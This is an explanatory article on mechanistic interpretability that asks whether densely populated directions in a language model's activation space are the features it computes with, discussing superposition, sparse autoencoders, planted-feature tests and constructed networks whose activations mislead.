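# Are densely populated directions in activation space the features a neural network computes with?

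## What "dense directions" means and why features are sought there

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In a language model, which predicts how a text continues, the first list encodes the text and the last holds a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The lists in between have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these intermediate numbers represent and how the network computes with them.

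Researchers often start by running the network on a large amount of text, recording the lists of numbers that one layer produces, and looking for directions around which those lists concentrate. They then assume that these directions are the network's features, the variables it computes with.

### Activation vectors, directions and features

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. If the list has $n$ entries, it marks a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) examines language models whose activation spaces have between 512 and 8,192 dimensions.

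A *direction* is a vector of length one in this space, written $\mathbf{d}$. The dot product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ multiplies $\mathbf{d}$ and the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ entry by entry and adds the results, which gives the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{d}$. Dividing by the length of $\mathbf{x}$ gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

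"Feature" has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They worked with the last, while conceding that it is slightly circular. They were more definite about the form that features take. A representation is linear, in their terms, if every feature $i$ has its own direction $\mathbf{W}_i$ and the activation vector is the sum

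$$\mathbf{x} = x_1\mathbf{W}_1 + x_2\mathbf{W}_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. The feature itself may depend on the text in a complicated way. Only the step from its strength to the activation vector is linear.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. *Superposition* is the use of these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than the layer has dimensions. The features then interfere, because an active feature also registers faintly along the directions of its neighbours. This interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once.

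Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

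*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is a much older way of choosing directions. It subtracts the average activation vector from every activation vector, then finds the direction along which the results vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all the earlier ones. PCA therefore returns at most $n$ directions. In a plane it returns at most two, so it cannot return all five directions from the center of a pentagon to its corners.

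All of this describes where activation vectors lie, not what the network does with them. Derivatives are one way to measure the latter. The *gradient* of an output lists its rates of change with respect to each entry of $\mathbf{x}$. For a layer with several outputs, the gradients stacked as rows form the *Jacobian* $J$. The product $J\mathbf{d}$ gives the response of all the outputs to a small step along $\mathbf{d}$. If this product is zero on every input in a connected region, moving along $\mathbf{d}$ within that region has no effect on the outputs. A zero at a single input is weaker evidence, since a larger step might still cross a threshold and change the output. The hypothesis examined in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also uses the size of such derivatives, taken with respect to the network's input, to measure a feature's importance to the predictions.

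### The sparse autoencoder

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list from the vectors alone. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. The standard tool for it in interpretability is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on recorded activation vectors. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an encoder first turns the activation vector into a set of coefficients:

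$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $M$ is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, or *latent*, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of offsets that set how strong a match must be before a latent responds. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the same rows, now written $\mathbf{f}_i$:

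$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is a constant $\alpha$ times the sum of the coefficients, which penalizes every active latent and so favors using few of them. A larger $\alpha$ makes the sums sparser but the reconstructions worse. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

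Later versions vary the details. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the encoder and decoder separate matrices and subtracted a learned offset from each vector before encoding it. Delisle and Tan mostly used TopK SAEs, which drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest coefficients; they set $k$ to 64. Researchers usually judge an SAE by its *L0*, the average number of active latents per input, and its *explained variance*, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total variance of the activation vectors.

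An SAE's loss is low when sums of a few of its directions closely approximate many activation vectors, so its dictionary follows the concentration of the data. The loss does not include the network's output. Bricken and colleagues pointed this out and considered it an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output could then serve as an independent check.

### Three meanings of "dense"

Papers on SAEs use the word "dense" for at least three things.

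*Directional density* is the sense that matters for the main question. It is the amount of the data that lies along or close to a given direction. A rough formula makes the idea concrete:

$$D_\tau(\mathbf{d}) = \text{share of inputs with } \cos(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}},\,\mathbf{d}) > \tau$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation vector and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The share needs a baseline, because any stretched cloud of points has many members near its long axis. A suitable baseline is the same share in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud with the same covariance, that is, with the same spread in every direction. A direction is dense to the extent that the data exceed this baseline. The formula is this text's own illustration and not a standard measure.

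It also has a limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, uses the pentagon to show that when two features are active together, the activation vector is the sum of their two directions. For neighbouring arms of equal strength, the sum lies midway, 36 degrees from each, so a cosine threshold of 0.99 counts it as near neither. With 64 equally strong features at right angles, the sum's cosine with each one is only 1/8. Data built from sparse sums therefore bunch near the flat wedges that small groups of directions span, but not necessarily along single lines. An SAE exploits this looser concentration.

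*Firing frequency* is the share of inputs on which a latent is active. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents that fire often "dense". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls firing frequency "activation density" and reports a family of latents for which it exceeds 90%. A latent can have high firing frequency without high directional density, because it can contribute a little to almost every activation vector even if none of those vectors points close to the latent's direction.

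Programmers and mathematicians call a vector dense if few of its entries are zero. Whether a vector is dense in this sense depends on the choice of axes. The vector (3, 3) has no zeros, but it would have only one non-zero entry if one of the axes ran along the diagonal.

### The assumption and where it came from

The idea that features are dense directions combines two claims. The first is that the variables a network computes with are directions in activation space. The second is that we can identify these directions by where the data concentrates.

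Elhage and colleagues argued for features as directions on the grounds that most of a network's arithmetic is linear. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored as a direction in one step, whereas decoding other formats would generally take more layers. They also cited earlier findings, such as directions in word representations that appear to track gender. They did not claim that every feature must be a direction, and they thought it very unclear how closely their small networks resemble real ones.

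The claim about concentration grew out of the idea of superposition. If a network stores many sparse features as directions, each activation vector will be a sum of a few of those directions. Cunningham and colleagues concluded from this that dictionary learning might recover the network's features, and in some settings where the true features are known, it does. But the argument only shows that sparse features produce concentrated data. Interpretability researchers need to infer features from the concentration, which might also come from the subject matter of the text or from by-products of the network's arithmetic that no later layer uses.

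Researchers were more guarded in the early papers than in later practice. Bricken and colleagues, who trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model, took no position on whether a network is in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They also worried that a very powerful dictionary-learning algorithm might recover information the network itself cannot access. Partly for this reason, they chose an SAE, whose encoder resembles an ordinary network layer and should be about equally capable. This precaution helps exclude information the network could not read from its activation vectors, but it does not show which information the network does read. By 2024 the method had spread to large models. The work Delisle and Tan build on includes Anthropic's extraction of features from Claude 3 Sonnet,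 one of its commercial models, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

### Activation features and model features

In a January 2025 post, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave separate names to the two things that the assumption equates. *Features of the activations*, or activation features, help to describe the statistics of the activation vectors. *Features of the model*, or model features, are the variables that the network's later computation uses.

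The post suggests a precise definition of each notion. Activation features are the parts produced by whichever way of breaking up a layer's activation vectors lets you write the vectors down in the fewest bits. Model features are defined using a causal graph of the whole network, in which every feature is a node and an edge runs from one feature to a later one if the first helps to compute the second. They are the features that make this graph simplest, with the fewest edges and with separate clusters for separate tasks. Neither definition comes with a procedure for finding the best decomposition.

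They do show why the answers can differ. The shortest description depends on the text the researcher feeds in, and Apollo Research reports that the features an SAE finds vary strongly with its training data. The graph depends on the weights, which stay the same whatever the text. One commenter on the post accepted its examples as plausible failures but still thought activation space was a very good place to start, because a layer's activation vector contains all the information the network needs for its prediction. That is a fair reason to look there, but we would still need a way to tell the needed information from the rest.

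The two kinds of feature can differ even in a layer with only two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let $x_1$ be +10 or −10 with equal probability, and let $x_2$ independently follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The rest of the network outputs $y = x_2$ without using $x_1$.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance | 99% | 1% |
| Data with cosine above 0.99 to the positive axis | 42% | 0% |
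| Same share in a Gaussian cloud of equal covariance | 31% | 0.5% |
| Gradient of the output | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of fixing the variable at its average | none | output becomes constant |

The variance of $x_1$ is 100 and that of $x_2$ is 1, so PCA picks $x_1$ as the first principal component, with 100/101 of the total variance. The data form two tight clusters on the $x_1$ axis, which is denser than its Gaussian baseline, while the direction of $x_2$ is emptier than its baseline. An SAE with two latents, no offsets and a limit of one active latent per input does best by pointing one latent at each cluster. It then explains 99% of the variance but discards $x_2$, the only variable that affects the output. With more latents and a higher limit, it could represent $x_2$ as well, but nothing in its loss would identify $x_2$ as the variable that affects the output.

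By Apollo Research's definitions, $x_1$ is an activation feature, because any short description of these vectors must include which cluster each belongs to. But it is not a model feature, because its node in the causal graph has no outgoing edge. Taking the gradient or fixing each variable shows this, and both methods use information that the activation vectors do not contain.

Lopsided variance of this kind is common in real language models. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, a single principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain almost all of the variance and still explain the rest of the activations poorly. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that one component unexplained. Unlike the largest direction in the example, the dominant component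 in these models has a use. It comes from a few extremely large activation values that help to steer attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens. When Delisle and Tan removed the component to train better SAEs, they put it back before passing the result to the model.

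## When features are dense directions: sparse sums with a known answer

The best case for the assumption is a network whose only task is to store sparse features. Its activation vectors are sums of a few directions by design, and it reads the features back along those same directions. Researchers have also tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from features they chose, so they could count how many of these features each SAE finds.

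### A network that only stores features

The network that stored five features as a pentagon is one of the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list of feature strengths $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Each strength is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network adds up the feature directions $\mathbf{W}_i$, each multiplied by its strength, to form an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with fewer than $n$ entries, then tries to reproduce the strengths from it:

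$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Training adjusts the directions $\mathbf{W}_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ to minimize the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is an importance that the researchers assign to feature $i$.

Feature $i$ adds the direction $\mathbf{W}_i$ to the activation vector, and $\mathbf{W}_i$ is also the gradient of output $i$ with respect to that vector wherever the ReLU is active. Activation features and model features therefore coincide, so correctly decomposing the activation vectors into sparse sums recovers the variables that the network stores and reads.

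In the pentagon, neighbouring arms are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 is active with strength 1, it reads as 0.31 on each neighbouring arm and −0.81 on each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. An offset of −0.31 removes the 0.31 readings too, but it also lowers feature 1's own reading from 1 to 0.69. This filtering works best when only one feature is active, and Elhage and colleagues show that inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss as sparsity increases.

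In this regime the features are also literally dense directions. When each of five features is absent 90% of the time, 59% of inputs contain no active feature, 33% contain exactly one and 8% contain more. So four in five non-zero activation vectors lie exactly on an arm of the pentagon.

The activation vectors show only what the network stores, which may be less than its input contains. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same kind of network with all features equally important. Depending on the data and the width of the layer, training may give some features a direction of almost zero length. An SAE cannot find these features, which is the right result if the aim is to describe the network rather than its input.

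A more general argument for expecting useful structure in activation vectors comes from training. Unlike photographs, whose statistics come from the world, activation vectors are produced by weights that training selected because they reduced the loss. If these vectors split into sums of a few directions, the weights must produce or preserve that pattern. Elhage and colleagues add that simple layers naturally produce directions, since a neuron that compares its input with a template responds more strongly when the match is closer. They also suggest that directions help a network generalize to inputs far from its training examples.

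This argument makes it reasonable to search activation space, but it applies both to patterns that later layers use and to patterns that the weights merely preserve. The toy model avoids this problem because it has no other task. Representing a feature with zero importance would not reduce its loss, so training would not push the model to use any of the layer's limited space for it.

### From one active latent to twenty

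If an SAE may use only one latent per input, training it amounts to a form of clustering. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the latent's direction, with length one, and let $\theta$ be the angle between $\mathbf{f}$ and the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. For angles below 90 degrees, the best coefficient is the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{f}$, and the squared error is

$$\|\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{f}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{x}\|^2\sin^2\theta$$

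The total loss is low when every activation vector makes a small angle with one of the latents. Minimizing it resembles k-means, a clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of several centers, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats. Here the centers are rays from the origin instead of points. The best ray for a group is the one along which the group's vectors have the largest total squared component.

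An SAE of this kind finds directional density, but the factor $\|\mathbf{x}\|^2$ gives more weight to long activation vectors, so a few very long vectors can affect a latent's direction as much as many short ones.

Researchers usually allow dozens of active latents, because they expect a language model to have many features active at once. If 20 equally strong features are active and nearly at right angles to each other, the activation vector has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ with each. A latent that matched one feature perfectly would account for only a twentieth of the vector's squared length. Clustering around single rays would not find the features.

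### How sparsity can identify a feature

An SAE can still find features that no activation vector points along. Suppose three features lie along the three axes of three-dimensional space. Every input activates exactly two of them, with strengths between 1 and 2, and all three pairs occur. The activation vectors then lie on three flat sheets, one for each pair of features. No vector comes within 26 degrees of an axis, so every feature has a directional density of zero at a cosine threshold of 0.99. The vectors cluster around the diagonals between the axes.

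Suppose we train an SAE with three latents on these vectors. If it can use only one latent per input, it reconstructs the data best when the latents point along the three diagonals, none of which is a feature. If it can use two, it can reconstruct the data perfectly, but only if its latents are the three features. Reconstructing every vector on a sheet takes two latents that lie in that sheet, so each of the three latents must lie in two of the three sheets. Two sheets meet only along the axis of the feature they share.

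So we should read the assumption more loosely than its name suggests. In sparse data, a feature is identifiable because it takes part in many different small combinations, and the densest single directions may be mixtures of features.

The example works because the sums are exactly sparse and the features appear in varied combinations. *Math for AI safety* cites classical theorems showing that, under these two conditions, the activation vectors determine the dictionary except for the order and scale of its entries, and a little noise changes the recovered dictionary only slightly. Real networks violate the conditions because their features occur together.

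Suppose one of the three pairs is removed, so that features 2 and 3 never appear together. Only two sheets remain. Feature 1 still lies where they meet, but perfect reconstruction no longer determines the direction of the latent for feature 2. That latent can point anywhere in its sheet as long as the data lie between it and feature 1. An SAE that also penalizes the sum of its coefficients then favors a tilted latent, 63 degrees from feature 1 instead of the true 90. The tilted latent responds as if it stood for one feature, but its direction mixes features 1 and 2. This makes the coefficients smaller, because the latent supplies some of feature 1 along with feature 2.

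In the extreme case, two features always appear together in a fixed proportion. Only their sum occurs in the data, so no method can tell them apart using only the activation vectors. The network might still read them separately, which would matter if one appeared alone in text the researchers had not recorded. For the cases in between, *Math for AI safety* lists as an open problem the question of when an SAE's loss leads to the true directions and when it leads to merged ones.

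Finding the dictionary is the hard part. If one already knows the directions, a standard procedure called compressed sensing can often recover the strengths exactly: among all the lists of strengths that reproduce the activation vector, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For $m$ random directions of which $s$ are active, the theorem that *Math for AI safety* cites requires a number of dimensions on the order of

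$$s\,\log(m/s)$$

An SAE has to learn the directions and the strengths together, and its encoder estimates the strengths with only one matrix multiplication and one nonlinear step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the nonlinear step matters with two features stored in a single dimension. If they point in opposite directions, the activation is $x_1 - x_2$, and a ReLU can read off whichever feature is active. This readout fails only when both are active at once, which becomes rare as the features become sparser. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however sparse the features are.

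### Tests with planted features

The theorems describe ideal conditions, so researchers also check SAEs by experiment. They choose a set of directions, generate activation vectors as sparse sums of them, train an SAE on the vectors and compare its dictionary with the original directions. One of the first such tests appeared in 2022 in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a post from an AI safety company. The test used twice as many features as dimensions, and some features were more common than others or tended to appear together.

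The SAE recovered almost all of the features when the sparsity penalty was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary had one to eight times as many entries as there were features. Moderate correlations therefore do not always prevent recovery. The researchers had thought it plausible that the SAE would reconstruct the data well and still miss the features, and this did happen when the penalty was too low. The results on a small language model looked different enough from those on artificial data that the researchers called for further experiments.

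Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the task harder. They argued that two features per dimension is too easy a test, because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

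Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and the strength $c_i$ varies around 1. Features switch on independently, and about 20 are active on average. In one version of the data, every feature has the same probability of being active, 0.625%. In the other, the probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6.3%, which gives them a long tail, as they appear to have in real models.

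The researchers trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and the correct average number of active latents:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest coefficients on every input.
- BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more than others.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the data by themselves.

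For each true feature they then measured the cosine with the nearest latent:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \cos(\mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)$$

With equal frequencies, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine above 0.8. With long-tailed frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered between 7% and 9%.

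TopK's near-perfect score when features were equally frequent shows that the data contained enough information to recover them and that training could do so. The other SAEs failed because their training converged to different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fewer alternative dictionaries are possible under TopK because it strictly limits the number of active latents for every input.

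A rough calculation shows why an SAE can reconstruct well without the true features. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one that best matches a given activation vector has a cosine of about 0.34 with it, compared with 0.22 for a typical active feature. Subtracting the matching component removes about 11% of the squared length. Repeating this 20 times, with a similar match each time, would leave only about a tenth of the squared length. An SAE's encoder cannot search this thoroughly, but a dictionary with none of the true features still has many ways to reach 67%.

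The exact percentages may not apply to language models. For 20 active features out of 3,200, $s\log(m/s)$ is about 101, and the space has 100 dimensions. The same researchers also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. These SAEs had 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active on average in a typical run. If those numbers matched the model's true features, $s\log(m/s)$ would be about 980, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. By this rule of thumb, the artificial data would be more than twice as crowded as the real data.

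Assuming that features occur independently is another simplification. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. The merged latents in the three-feature example support this, but Elhage and colleagues observed that their trained networks often gave orthogonal directions to features that occur together, which should make those features easier to separate than if their directions were random. Some features may not fit the model at all. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that features can have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

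Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four types on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) whose artificial features have structured correlations. The table gives the explained variance and the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent, for SAEs with 20 and with 100 active latents.

| SAE type | Explained variance (20) | Average cosine (20) | Explained variance (100) | Average cosine (100) |
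|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK again came closest to the true features. Explained variance was again a poor guide to recovery. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but their average cosines were 0.64 and 0.49, respectively. It is unclear whether TopK's advantage extends beyond artificial data. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on a language model, SAEs with frozen random components were competitive with fully trained ones for TopK and the other SAE types alike.

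### Why SAEs miss rare features

Almost all the features that the SAEs recovered from the long-tailed data were among the most frequent. TopK gives the clearest evidence that frequency was responsible for the missed features, because it recovered nearly all the features when the frequencies were equal and less than half when they were not. The other types failed even with equal frequencies, so frequency cannot be their only problem. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the other types, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

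The bias follows from the SAE's loss. Suppose that a dictionary leaves out feature $i$ and that no other latent makes up for it. The reconstruction then loses $c_i\mathbf{f}_i$ whenever the feature is active, which happens with probability $p_i$. The average squared error rises by about

$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$ is the feature's average squared strength when it is active. This strength is the same for all features in the experiment, so a feature's contribution to the loss is proportional to its frequency. The highest possible frequency is about 20,000 times the lowest, and so is the corresponding contribution.

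Rare features have little effect on the loss. The most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of the variance, while the rarer half, some 1,600 features, accounts for about 0.7%. An SAE could miss that entire half and still explain more than 99% of the variance. A second latent for a common combination of features can easily lower the loss more than a first latent for a rare feature. Rare features also appear in few training examples, about three per million inputs for the rarest.

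Unlike the SAE's loss, the toy network's own loss weights each feature by its importance $I_i$. Leaving out feature $i$ raises this loss in proportion to $I_i\,p_i$, the importance times the frequency, so a rare feature is worth storing if it is important enough. The SAE also cannot recover importance from the length of a feature's direction, because in the toy model this length is close to 1 for every feature that the network fully represents.

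Features this rare are plausible in real models. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, who are probably mentioned far less than once in a million tokens. A feature for one of these people could determine the model's answer to a question about that person and still contribute almost nothing to the SAE's loss. High explained variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary contains the feature a researcher would need to explain how the model answers such a question.

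## Constructed networks whose activations mislead

An SAE can miss even features that are common in the data, because a network can use its activation vectors in ways that cannot be seen from the vectors alone. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq describe four such networks in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the January 2025 post in which Apollo Research distinguished activation features from model features. They mostly discuss SAEs, but they intend the argument to cover any method that decomposes one layer's activation vectors in isolation, including PCA and the study of single neurons. The networks are thought experiments, and small numerical versions make it possible to check each failure.

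### Curves that the network does not follow

The post begins with a network that receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computes some function of them. Every input in the data falls on a complicated curve, so $x$ and $y$ are closely related, but the network doesn't use this relationship in its computation. A researcher studying the activation vectors would notice the curve and might think the network represents it.

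Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 1, with the data spread evenly around it. The network computes $|x| + |y|$, using two neurons that depend only on $x$ and two that depend only on $y$. An SAE with eight latents, one of them active per input, has the lowest loss when its latents are evenly spaced around the circle, and it then explains 95% of the variance. Because the circle is symmetric, rotating all the latents together doesn't change the loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor latents that line up with the $x$ and $y$ axes.

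Removing any of these latents changes the output, because each points at least partly along $x$ or $y$. The network does not use the relationship between the two numbers, but that relationship is not a direction that one could delete. At (0.2, 0.3), which is off the circle, the relationship no longer holds, yet the network follows the same rule as before and outputs 0.5. On the circle, one could describe the output just as accurately as a function of the angle, so comparing inputs with outputs on the original data cannot show which description matches the computation.

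This network need not be unusual. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that any realistic dataset contains far more statistical relationships than a finite network can learn to use. Activation vectors are transformations of the data, so they will retain many of the unused relationships. Fully understanding the activation vectors could therefore be harder than understanding the network.

An SAE can also divide a curve differently from the network. On the circle, going from 8 latents to 16 raises the explained variance from 95% to nearly 99%. A larger dictionary cuts the curve into smaller pieces, and nothing in the loss makes the division stop at the pieces that matter to later layers. In the post's second example, the curve runs through a ten-dimensional space and an SAE covers it with 500 latents, while later layers respond to 100 different directions. These directions follow most of the curve more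 coarsely than the SAE, but they may follow a few crucial stretches more finely.

For example, the curve could represent temperatures from −50 to 50 degrees Celsius, all equally common. Each of the 500 latents would cover 0.2 degrees. If the network's task depends mainly on whether water freezes, the network might use half of its 100 directions for temperatures between −1 and 1, at 0.04 degrees each, and the other half for all other temperatures, at about 2 degrees each. One latent would then combine five of the network's directions near freezing, while about ten latents would share a single direction elsewhere.

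SAEs do divide curves in this way in a real model. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) examined GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that adds a position vector to each token's own vector. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors. An SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on sequences of up to 128 tokens, used only about 50 latents for position, and most of them covered a range of positions. Past position 128, these latents responded as though the token were much earlier in the text, and the reconstruction error rose sharply. The number and placement of the latents therefore depend a good deal on how the SAE was trained.

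The GPT-2 result supports only half the example, because the study did not measure whether, or how, later layers divide up the positions. Chughtai and Bushnaq note that data on a curve cannot really be represented as a set of discrete, sparsely active features, and a network could read such a curve with a few smooth functions instead. The example's network, with 100 directions of its own, is still hypothetical.

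### Color and shape

In the next example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could use one for each color and each shape, so that two are active on every input, or one for each kind of object, so that only one is active. The second option is sparser, so the SAE learns latents for combinations such as "blue square", although no later layer reads these combinations.

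Sparsity does not always favor combinations, as Apollo Research acknowledged in a reply beneath the post. Suppose there are two factors with $n$ possible entries each, and that $k_1$ entries of one factor and $k_2$ of the other are active at once. A factored code has $2n$ latents, of which $k_1 + k_2$ are active. A combined code has a latent for each of the $n^2$ pairs. If a latent fires whenever both of its parts are present, $k_1k_2$ are active. The combined code is sparser when

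$$k_1k_2 < k_1 + k_2, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad (k_1-1)(k_2-1) < 1$$

For whole numbers of at least 1, this holds only if one of the factors has a single active entry. With $k$ active entries in both factors, the comparison is between $k^2$ and $2k$:

| Active entries per factor ($k$) | Combined code ($k^2$) | Factored code ($2k$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

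In the reply's example, each factor has nine entries, three of which are active. The combined code has 81 latents with 9 active, and the factored code has 18 latents with 6 active, so a well-tuned SAE should learn the factored code.

That conclusion relies on counting active latents. Many SAEs instead penalize the sum of the coefficients, which changes the result. Suppose all the color and shape directions are at right angles and every active entry has strength 1. The factored code uses $2k$ coefficients of 1, which add up to $2k$. In the combined code, each latent points midway between a color and a shape, and a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}/k$ on each of the $k^2$ active latents rebuilds the vector exactly. Their sum is $\sqrt{2}\,k$, which is 29% less for every $k$. So if the dictionary has room for all the pairs, the penalty can favor combinations even at $k = 3$.

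*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tested the smallest case, a toy network that stored two pairs of features in two dimensions. Every input activated one feature from each pair. The network gave each pair its own axis, with the two features pointing in opposite directions. SAEs trained on the activation vectors mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations of one feature from each pair. This held across a hundredfold range of both learning rates and sparsity penalties.

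In one version of the data, the two active features always had the same strength. Every activation vector then lay exactly on a diagonal, and the post acknowledges that the combinations are probably the more natural description. But the SAEs also learned the diagonals, and more cleanly, when the strengths varied independently, because the diagonals gave a lower penalty. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the coefficients add up to 1 on average with the true features and to about 0.94 with the diagonals. When three quarters of the inputs contained only a single feature, more of the SAEs found the true features, but not reliably. The true features give the lower penalty in that case, so the remaining failures probably come from training that settled on a worse solution.

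Two pairs are a special case because they have as many combinations as features. According to the same post, SAEs should recover the true features as the sets grow and each combination becomes rarer. The GPT-2 SAE is consistent with this. Every token has one identity and one position, so a code with one latent per token-position pair would be sparser than one with separate latents for each. But the 50,257 tokens and 128 positions form about 6.4 million pairs, far too many for 24,576 latents, and the SAE's latents for tokens and positions were largely separate. The failure requires both data with one active entry per factor, which is common, and few enough combinations to fit in the dictionary.

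Even a factored code can differ from the one a network uses. Let $b$ be 1 for blue objects and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for squares and 0 otherwise. One network might read $b$ and $s$ separately, while another might have a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b + s - 1)$, which is 1 for blue squares and 0 otherwise. Both networks could work from identical activation vectors, so no analysis of those vectors can show whether "blue square" is a model feature. Apollo Research's main point in the reply was that the code a network uses need not be the sparsest one.

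### By-products of computing a function

In the last of the four examples, a layer of ten neurons receives a single number $x$ and has to output $x^2$. Each neuron computes a function of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b)$, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten results.

For a concrete version, let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1. Five neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - t)$ and five compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - t)$, with $t$ equal to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in each group. Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 on each group then give $x^2$ to within 0.01. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation vector and $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of ten weights, the output is

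$$y = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}$$

Only the component of $\mathbf{a}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ affects the output. The components in the nine perpendicular dimensions are a by-product of approximating a curve with straight pieces.

PCA cannot single out $\mathbf{v}$ because it uses only the covariance of the ten activations, which does not depend on the output weights. Replacing those weights with ones that compute $|x|$ would leave the principal components unchanged. The network is also symmetric in that changing the sign of $x$ swaps the two groups of neurons, so each principal component has either equal or opposite weights on the two groups. The first component has opposite weights, so it is exactly perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$.

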